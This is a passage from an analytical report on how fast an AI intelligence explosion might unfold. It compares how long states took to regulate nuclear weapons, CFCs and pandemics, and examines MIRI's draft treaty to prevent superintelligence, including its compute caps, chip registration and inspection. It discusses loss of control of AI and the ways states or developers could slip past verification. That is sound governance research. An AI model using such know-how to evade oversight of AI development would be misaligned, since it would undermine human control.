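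Some research tasks might remain beyond AI. Suppose a project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does half the work instantly. The project then goes only twice as fast, however many copies of the AI there are. For it to go ten times as fast, AI would have to take over nine-tenths of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model of AI research. In the model, efficiency gains provide more AI labour for the tasks that AI can already do, while capability gains reduce the share that only people can do. A company could make its AI much cheaper to run and still be limited by how fast its few human experts can work.

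The evidence for r is also weak. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that existing estimates come from years when the supply of chips was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might have found it much less useful. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

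### Thorstad on diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which Riley Harris has summarised, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within years or months lacks support. He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and people should consider it unlikely until someone provides that evidence.

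Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research. By one leading estimate, research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that period. AI also depends on several components, including algorithms and storage, and whichever is hardest to improve could hold back the rest. Energy, money and the physical limits of chips might slow progress further.

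He adds that more computing power may add disappointingly little intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but nobody would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance on problems such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

Thorstad also criticizes the main arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers inferred from cases such as Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than other people and helped invent the computer, that more intelligence brings at least proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that such cases show this only at particular moments, while an explosion would require it to remain true as intelligence keeps increasing. Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant research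 effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, but the effort had grown enormously.

The history of chips supports Thorstad's argument less than it appears to. Between 1971 and 2014, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which is the figure Davidson and colleagues start from when they estimate r for chip technology. Each researcher achieved far less than before, yet r was well above 1, so progress could have accelerated if the chips had been doing the research themselves.

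Thorstad's point about intelligence is harder to answer. If every doubling of computing power adds only a small, fixed amount of ability, AI might never become brilliant quickly. But twice the computing power can also run twice as many copies, which doubles the research labour even if the copies are no cleverer. A million competent researchers can probably replace one genius on some problems but not on others.

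In the discussion below the summary, critics objected that standard growth models predict explosive growth despite diminishing returns if AI can replace most human labour. A defender of the paper replied that it treats diminishing returns as only one reason for doubt. The defender also distinguished *accelerated* growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. Thorstad's arguments are mainly about accelerating growth. But if technology jumped to ten times its present pace and then held steady, governments would still face a century of change in a decade, even though this would not be a singularity in his sense.

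### Luuk on the time experiments take

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, makes a different objection in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk argues that intelligence helps people choose the right experiment but doesn't make it run any faster. A superintelligence developing a new biotechnology would still have to wait for cells to grow.

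Luuk turns this into a mathematical bound. An agent's intelligence, β, is a number between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share q of all the hypotheses would lead to progress, the agent's chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)q. The advantage of a more intelligent agent over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their chances:

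M = (β_high + (1 − β_high)q) / (β_low + (1 − β_low)q)

If half of all hypotheses are productive, a perfect chooser (β = 1) makes progress only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one (β = 0.1), because guessing also works well. If one in a hundred is productive, the perfect chooser is 9.2 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed β_high/β_low, which is 10 here, however rare productive hypotheses become.

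In Luuk's simulations, each test took one unit of time in a digital field and 100 units in a physical one. Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units to finish in the physical field, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. So a large advantage over people doesn't necessarily mean rapid progress.

The bound follows from the definitions, but the limit of 10 comes from setting ordinary intelligence at 0.1. Luuk also simulates much weaker agents, and the limit relative to the weakest is about a thousand. Nobody knows what value human scientists should have. The model also fixes the length of each test and has the agent try one hypothesis at a time. A superintelligence might run thousands of tests at once, design shorter ones, or learn more from each.

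Luuk accepts that digital fields allow much faster trial and error, and research on AI software is mostly digital. Luuk's argument is therefore stronger against a sudden revolution in medicine or manufacturing than against a software explosion. Luuk also uses "fast" to mean minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" to mean months to years. A take-off of months is fast by the definitions used here, so governments could have very little time even if Luuk is right.

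### The evidence of late 2026

AI already does part of the research that improves it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic says full recursive self-improvement has not happened yet and is "not inevitable".

More code doesn't necessarily mean better AI, so the evaluation organisation METR sent a small team to find out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The team spent eleven weeks there between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true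 figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

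Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even those who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique may speed up progress only temporarily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are hard to check, which probably include many of the judgments involved in choosing research directions.

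None of these figures measures r. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier, which saved researchers trips to the library, including the researchers who were designing better photocopiers. That feedback loop also sped up research, but it died out almost immediately. METR's estimate shows that AI is helping people do research considerably faster, but it can't show whether the gains will keep compounding once AI has taken over the easier tasks.

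Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the sceptics, who expected bottlenecks. But METR studied a company where people still direct the research, and some bottlenecks may appear only when people no longer direct it.

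It may also be hard to tell when a take-off has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic already has a similar threshold, which is met when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an earlier warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A treaty that relied on such a trigger would need inspectors who could see the evidence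 Anthropic redacted, and a rule for what to do when they disagreed.

### Which speeds are likely

A take-off lasting decades now looks unlikely. The pace of progress at one leading company has roughly doubled in a year, even though AI has not yet taken over most of the research. For the take-off to last decades, that acceleration would have to stall soon, perhaps because r is well below 1 or because the measured gains don't extend to the harder parts of research. Both are possible, but sceptics now have to explain why the trend would stop.

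A take-off lasting days or weeks also looks unlikely. Training a leading model takes about three months, experiments need chips, and even Davidson and Houlden's optimistic assumptions don't produce thirty years of progress in one year. A take-off could plausibly last anywhere from several months to perhaps ten years, and the evidence on r is too poor to narrow that range much. States that began negotiating now might finish a treaty in time if the take-off were near the long end of the range, but near the short end they would probably have to rely on rules already in force.

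Policy could also change the speed, but Forethought's estimates deliberately leave out regulation. In the example with r = 2, a rule that no doubling may take less than three months would stretch the ten doublings from 20 months to 34. In Luuk's digital simulations, requiring authorisation for some steps cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because waiting for permission took up a much larger share of the faster agent's time.

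## How quickly states have acted on dangerous technologies

A rule that slows AI research is useful only if governments can bring it into force before that research is done. Earlier technologies give some idea of how long that takes. Nuclear weapons are the most instructive case, because many well-informed people concluded after 1945 that the bomb had made a world of separate states untenable.

### One world or none

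In early 1946 the Federation of American Scientists, newly founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, published a one-dollar paperback, *One World or None*. It included contributions from Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and J. Robert Oppenheimer, and sold about 100,000 copies. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, the book said that one bomb exploding over Manhattan would kill 300,000 people.

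The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) sets out the two premises the scientists started from. Any technically advanced country could build the bomb, so there was no secret to keep, and no defence would be good enough when a single aircraft could destroy a city. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* quotes an essay in which Einstein concluded that "there is only one way out", a supranational organization that would make it impossible for any country to wage war.

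Both premises held up. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and no country has a defence it would trust against a large missile attack. But neither world government nor nuclear war has followed. Deudney (2024) writes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that such thinking dominated the debate until about 1960, partly because people expected a nuclear war very soon unless states changed the world order. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), even the leading realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded around 1960 that a world state had become logically necessary.

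Separate states have survived for eighty years without a nuclear war, and they have agreed on a number of narrow rules. The choice in the book's title didn't include that possibility. The absence of nuclear war may be partly luck, so it doesn't prove that the present arrangement is safe.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at a rule was broad. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, an American under secretary of state, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The committee's experts thought inspections alone would not be enough. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima. He gave private industry a larger role in mining and demanded "immediate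 and certain" punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks, and only then discuss how to check compliance. The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's main points on 30 December by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946). But the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

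Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined". The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the United States could have learned Soviet secrets, then backed out and kept its bombs. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet military to a foreign power. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last for many years, although two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

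The quarrel over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed to. Henry Wallace, then commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, whether or not anyone had a veto.

The Baruch Plan failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted the deal enough, not because governments were slow. Governments had a detailed scheme within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. Both countries continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

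### Herz and the end of the territorial state

The political scientist John Herz made the most careful argument that the atomic bomb had ended the separate state's viability. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he wrote that the meaning and function of the sovereign nation-state had "become doubtful". As Stirk (2005) explains in *John H. Herz*, Herz reasoned that a modern state could claim authority over its territory because it could defend it. Fortifications and armies formed a "hard shell" around the population, and a ruler whom no outsider could coerce was sovereign. Economic blockade, propaganda and bombers had already weakened this protection. Nuclear missiles bypassed it entirely, so the state could no longer provide the defence that justified its authority.

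Herz changed his mind in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968). He now saw signs of a "new territoriality". Long-range missiles, for example, had made the superpowers less dependent on foreign bases. He was still pessimistic about whether this would last, but he no longer expected a larger political unit to take over if it didn't, and wrote that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos".

The United Nations had 82 members at the end of 1957 and has 193 now. Herz was right that states could no longer shield their territory from attack, but protection was never the only thing that held them together. They also paid pensions and ran schools, and Stirk notes that Herz himself later wrote about how welfare had given Western states legitimacy. Predicting from a technology's power alone that an institution must collapse, or that a new one can never form, risks repeating Herz's mistake.

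### The rules that states did make

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016), 81 nations unanimously approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 23 October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, writes that this major step towards worldwide control came more than ten years after people first suggested it. The agency was also much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. It promoted civilian nuclear power and inspected the plants and materials that governments placed under its supervision, but it owned no mines and had no power over any country's weapons. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964.

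A ban on nuclear tests took nearly as long. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, and calls for a ban soon followed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in 1958, but spent years arguing over how many inspections were needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished the text in less than two weeks. The treaty took effect that October. Radioactive fallout declined sharply, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The arms race continued, with well over a thousand more tests underground.

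The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came closest to binding rules with inspection. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the treaty as the source of the commitments and the IAEA as the body that checks compliance.

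President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and American pressure also kept countries from building bombs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. The treaty also didn't stop the superpowers from adding to their arsenals, which together peaked in the 1980s.

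The treaty's members still disagree about it. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that their 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures over other regional disputes in 2015 and 2022. Khotcholava (2026) found the same divisions six months later. But the ban on acquiring weapons and the inspections don't depend on a successful conference, so the treaty can keep working even when members can't agree on a closing statement.

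*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports Boudreaux's explanation of why the superpowers accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after rejecting the Baruch Plan. By then they had become vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, the timing of the NPT had little to do with how fast diplomats can work, because the great powers could not agree until the arms race had made them roughly equal.

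### Response times compared

States have sometimes acted faster on dangers other than nuclear weapons. The table shows how many months passed between an event that made each danger hard to ignore and a binding rule on states, or the closest they came to one.

| Rule | Counted from | Counted to | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | In force, October 1986 | 6 |
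| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | In force, January 1989 | 44 |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | First duties for makers of general-purpose AI, August 2025 | 51 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Covid emergency declared, January 2020 | Adopted, May 2025 | 64 |
| Partial test ban | Bikini test, March 1954 | In force, October 1963 | 115 |
| IAEA | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 144 |
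| NPT | Hiroshima, August 1945 | In force, March 1970 | 295 |

The starting dates involve some judgment. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. If the count starts then, the Montreal Protocol took 174 months instead of 44. If the count for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) starts in 1958, when Ireland proposed such a treaty, its time falls by more than half.

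The table also omits efforts that produced nothing, such as the Baruch Plan, so it makes governments look faster than they are. But nobody was in a hurry for most of the months it counts, so the two weeks in July 1963 are better evidence of how fast great powers can work once they want a deal.

The accident convention was adopted and took effect quickly mainly because it required little of states. A state must tell its neighbours when radioactive material might cross their borders, but it can keep running any reactors it likes. Chernobyl had made the need obvious, since a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident. The IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before, so its experts didn't have to start from nothing. Finally, only three states had to join for the convention to enter into force.

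The Montreal Protocol is a better comparison for AI, because it restricted a profitable industry. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, expecting to sell substitutes. Members agreed not to trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join, and poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. Diplomats had also agreed on a framework convention in 1985 with almost no obligations, so they could add limits later without arguing again about the basics. At first the protocol only required members to halve their use of CFCs. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without a new round of ratification, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

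Covid was far more destructive than Chernobyl, yet governments took almost two years to decide to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They then argued for more than three years, largely over whether countries that share samples of a new virus should get a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines. When they adopted the text, they left the details of vaccine sharing to an annex, and no country could sign the agreement until the annex was finished. The agreement also needs sixty ratifications to take effect.

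The European Union has a standing legislature that can bind its members, so it could pass the AI Act without ratifying a treaty. The Act still took more than three years to pass, partly because ChatGPT appeared halfway through and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. They then gave companies another year to prepare, and the Commission could not fine the makers of those models until August 2026.

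### The condition for acting in time

If states begin only when a take-off begins, they act in time only if

recognition + negotiation + implementation < take-off

where each term is a length of time. In the simple model of AI research described earlier, with a first doubling of six months, AI software takes 20, 26, 38, 60 or 321 months to double ten times, depending on the returns to research. Only the accident convention would have been ready within the first three of these times. The Montreal Protocol and the first duties under the EU AI Act would also have fitted into 60 months, and the pandemic agreement would have just missed. Every rule in the table fits into 321 months, including the NPT.

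In the faster cases, a rule has to take effect well before the doublings end to do much good. When ten doublings take 20 months, the first five take 17 months and the last five take only three. A treaty that took effect in month 17 could still govern half the doublings, but if it were delayed until month 20 it would govern none.

Forecasts of a very fast start leave states even less time. If the first doubling took 11 days and the returns to research matched the central estimate, the ten doublings would take a little over two months, which is less time than even the accident convention took. That estimate is probably too short, because the simple formula leaves out the delays from experiments and training runs.

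But states can start early. If they recognise the danger two years before take-off, they have two more years to act, which makes the condition much easier to meet. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines are a small-scale example of an early start.

### How a partial agreement changes the deadline

Diplomats can first reach a crude agreement that slows the research, then use the extra time to negotiate a better one. The inequality is therefore misleading if it suggests that take-off happens at a fixed speed.

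In the 20-month case, the software has doubled about two and a half times after 12 months. If the main developers' governments then agree on an interim rule that each further doubling must take at least six months, the remaining seven and a half doublings take about 45 months instead of eight, and the whole process lasts roughly 57 months. That would have been long enough for the Montreal Protocol, which took 44 months, and for the EU's rules, which took 51. An interim rule that arrived in month 18 would be much less valuable, because the software would already have doubled more than six times.

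In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb ever built. An informal pause can therefore last long enough to matter, even between enemies, but a government can also use it to prepare for more tests.

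Negotiations can also shorten the take-off, because a company that expects strict limits next year has a reason to train its biggest model this year. Limits that bind only some countries may move the work to others, although the move would take time if it required new data centres. The effect of a partial agreement therefore depends on whether it covers the leading countries and whether they can see each other complying.

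### Where AI differs

Governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe expect such companies to advance the science whatever governments do. Private ownership could make control easier in one way, since a state can license or fine a company under ordinary law without giving up weapons of its own. Private companies also made CFCs, but DuPont could expect to sell substitutes. A company told to stop building more capable AI would have no comparable substitute to sell.

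Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can strike back after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If the superpowers accepted the NPT because they had reached a stalemate, rivals in AI may never reach one. They might still agree to a treaty out of fear of losing control of AI, since that would threaten the leader as much as the follower.

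Software can also be copied at almost no cost, which makes delay more dangerous. Uranium enrichment requires an industrial plant, and South Africa could dismantle its nuclear bombs and let inspectors confirm it. The ozone layer is recovering even though the protocol came years after the first warning. But if somebody steals a dangerous AI model and publishes it, no later treaty can get every copy back. A treaty to prevent this would have to take effect before the first leak, which could come long before the end of the take-off. Running a model in millions of copies still requires chips, so inspectors could limit its large-scale use even after a leak if they could track large stocks of chips.

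Finally, no disaster has made the danger of AI obvious to everyone. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did this for nuclear weapons, while accidents with AI may seem subtle or fantastic until they happen. Without such an event, governments would disagree about whether the take-off had started, and recognizing it could take up most of the time available to act.

But governments don't always wait for proof. In September 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. Covid showed that even an obvious disaster does not always lead to quick agreement. If governments finished the text of an agreement in advance and tied it to the kind of trigger that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, they would not have to start negotiating in the middle of an emergency.

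## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft of a treaty to prevent superintelligence, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they are as pessimistic about superintelligence as people who think it can't be governed. They write that AI capable of permanently disempowering people "would plausibly lead to human extinction", and that companies are not on track to make such AI safe. They conclude that governments should stop anyone from building it, for decades if necessary.

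The drafters thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will was missing. A draft can't prove that an institution could prevent superintelligence, but anyone who claims that none could should be able to say which articles would fail.

### The rules

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other powers later. A technical body under a director-general would keep a register of chips and approve training runs, subject to a veto by either country. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could change a limit immediately, and the change would hold for thirty days before the Council had to approve it. The rules could therefore change much faster than if each change had to be ratified.

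The main limits apply to training, the process that produces a new AI model. These limits are set in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model. A developer planning to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller training runs would need no permission. Developers could use up to 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

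These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, since developers have already published many of them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft treaty, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared building open to inspection. Running continuously, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, which a thousand H100s can do in twelve days. Governments would have 120 days to register all clusters above the 16-chip threshold,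 and inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would let developers do more with the computing power they were still allowed. The restrictions cover research on general training methods, on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Medical AI and other specialised uses would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical.

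A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters first.

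Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. In an appendix, they sketch one possible path in six stages, without dates. The American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Their officials would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage, the two countries would negotiate binding limits and try out inspections on each other, and in the fourth, the full treaty would take effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. This gradual approach worked for the ozone layer, but AI would keep improving during the first three stages, which would make the treaty harder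 to enforce.

### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that checking compliance with many kinds of AI agreement is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon".

Verification would take substantial political will and some help from the countries under inspection, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The paper borrows its framework from the IAEA, which checks whether a government's declaration is both correct and complete. For AI, inspectors would have to confirm what the declared chips are doing and search for undeclared ones.

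Large undeclared sites are the easiest to find. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. Sales records would help with smaller ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Under the timetable in the treaty's appendix, governments would monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day and more than 100 by the hundredth. The appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the treaty itself requires all clusters to be monitored within 120 days.

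Smuggling makes a complete count harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1,000 of those chips, one per cent of the lower estimate, someone who assembled them in one place could exceed the upper limit in twelve days.

The technology for checking what declared chips are doing is still unfinished. Training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, so that the chips could run old models but not train new ones. Monitoring devices inside the chips would be more precise, but Scher and colleagues expected it to take another two to five years to develop versions that could resist tampering by a government's engineers. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that this work still has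 to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Until it does, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off.

Nobody yet knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a model. Barnett, one of the treaty's four authors, explains that ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and the largest open models take only about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape registration could run such a model.

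That is acceptable only if existing models are fairly harmless. The treaty's commentary assumes that, as of August 2025, they could do little to advance superintelligence. This assumption now looks doubtful, since METR tentatively attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. If existing models can do useful AI research, inspectors must also check what those models are working on, and Scher and colleagues warn that such checks might become impossible as AI improves.

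Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, and all five are technical, such as more efficient algorithms or the release of a dangerous model. Of the four he considers reversible, three are political: lobbying by AI companies, refusal to allow inspections, and unwillingness to enforce the rules. A new government could remove much of this political resistance, but perhaps too late to help. On this view, governance is possible now but could become impossible later, and Barnett says nobody can predict when that would happen.

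### How fast a compute limit weakens

The treaty limits computing power because inspectors can measure it, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, then after t months it has fallen from C₀ to

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an older estimate of eight months for h, along with two similar estimates. At that rate, the number of operations a model needs would halve six times in four years, falling by a factor of 2⁶ = 64. A model that needed 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty took effect would need only 10²⁴ four years later, so a fixed limit would no longer rule it out.

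Newer estimates are higher and vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, estimates about 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6 when training data and model size stay the same.

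The table shows what these rates would mean. Its last column is based on the assumption that the technical body lowers the 16-chip threshold just fast enough to keep unregistered clusters from reaching the same abilities.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Fall over four years | Time until the threshold is one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 18 months | 7-fold | 71 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 16-fold | 48 months |
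| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 64-fold | 32 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10,000-fold | 14 months |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 6 million-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 13 million-fold | 8 months |

If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell tenfold a year, the treaty would weaken quickly. On the day it took effect, the owner of 16 H100s would need two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. Two years later, the owner could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about a week, using 10²² operations, without having to tell anyone. Lowering the limits would help for a while, but inspectors would soon have to register single chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues, who assumed a threefold yearly fall, doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

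The treaty therefore depends heavily on its limits on research. If those limits slowed progress tenfold, the halving time would rise from 3.6 months to three years, and the threshold would take twelve years to fall from 16 chips to one, instead of 14 months. No government has ever tried to slow software research by that much. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. The transformer, for example, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

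How long the treaty's limits would last also depends on what caused past gains in efficiency. Epoch AI suggests that much of the progress came from better training data, including text written by stronger models. In one early example, a small model kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities after training with 3 per cent of the compute. Developers could keep using stronger models in this way under the treaty, because those models would still be running and the list of approved techniques applies only above 10²² operations. But the transformer's advantage over an older design grows with the size of the training run. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, it was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other advances follow the same pattern, a cap on the size of training runs would also slow the gains in efficiency, and the limits would last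 longer than the table suggests.

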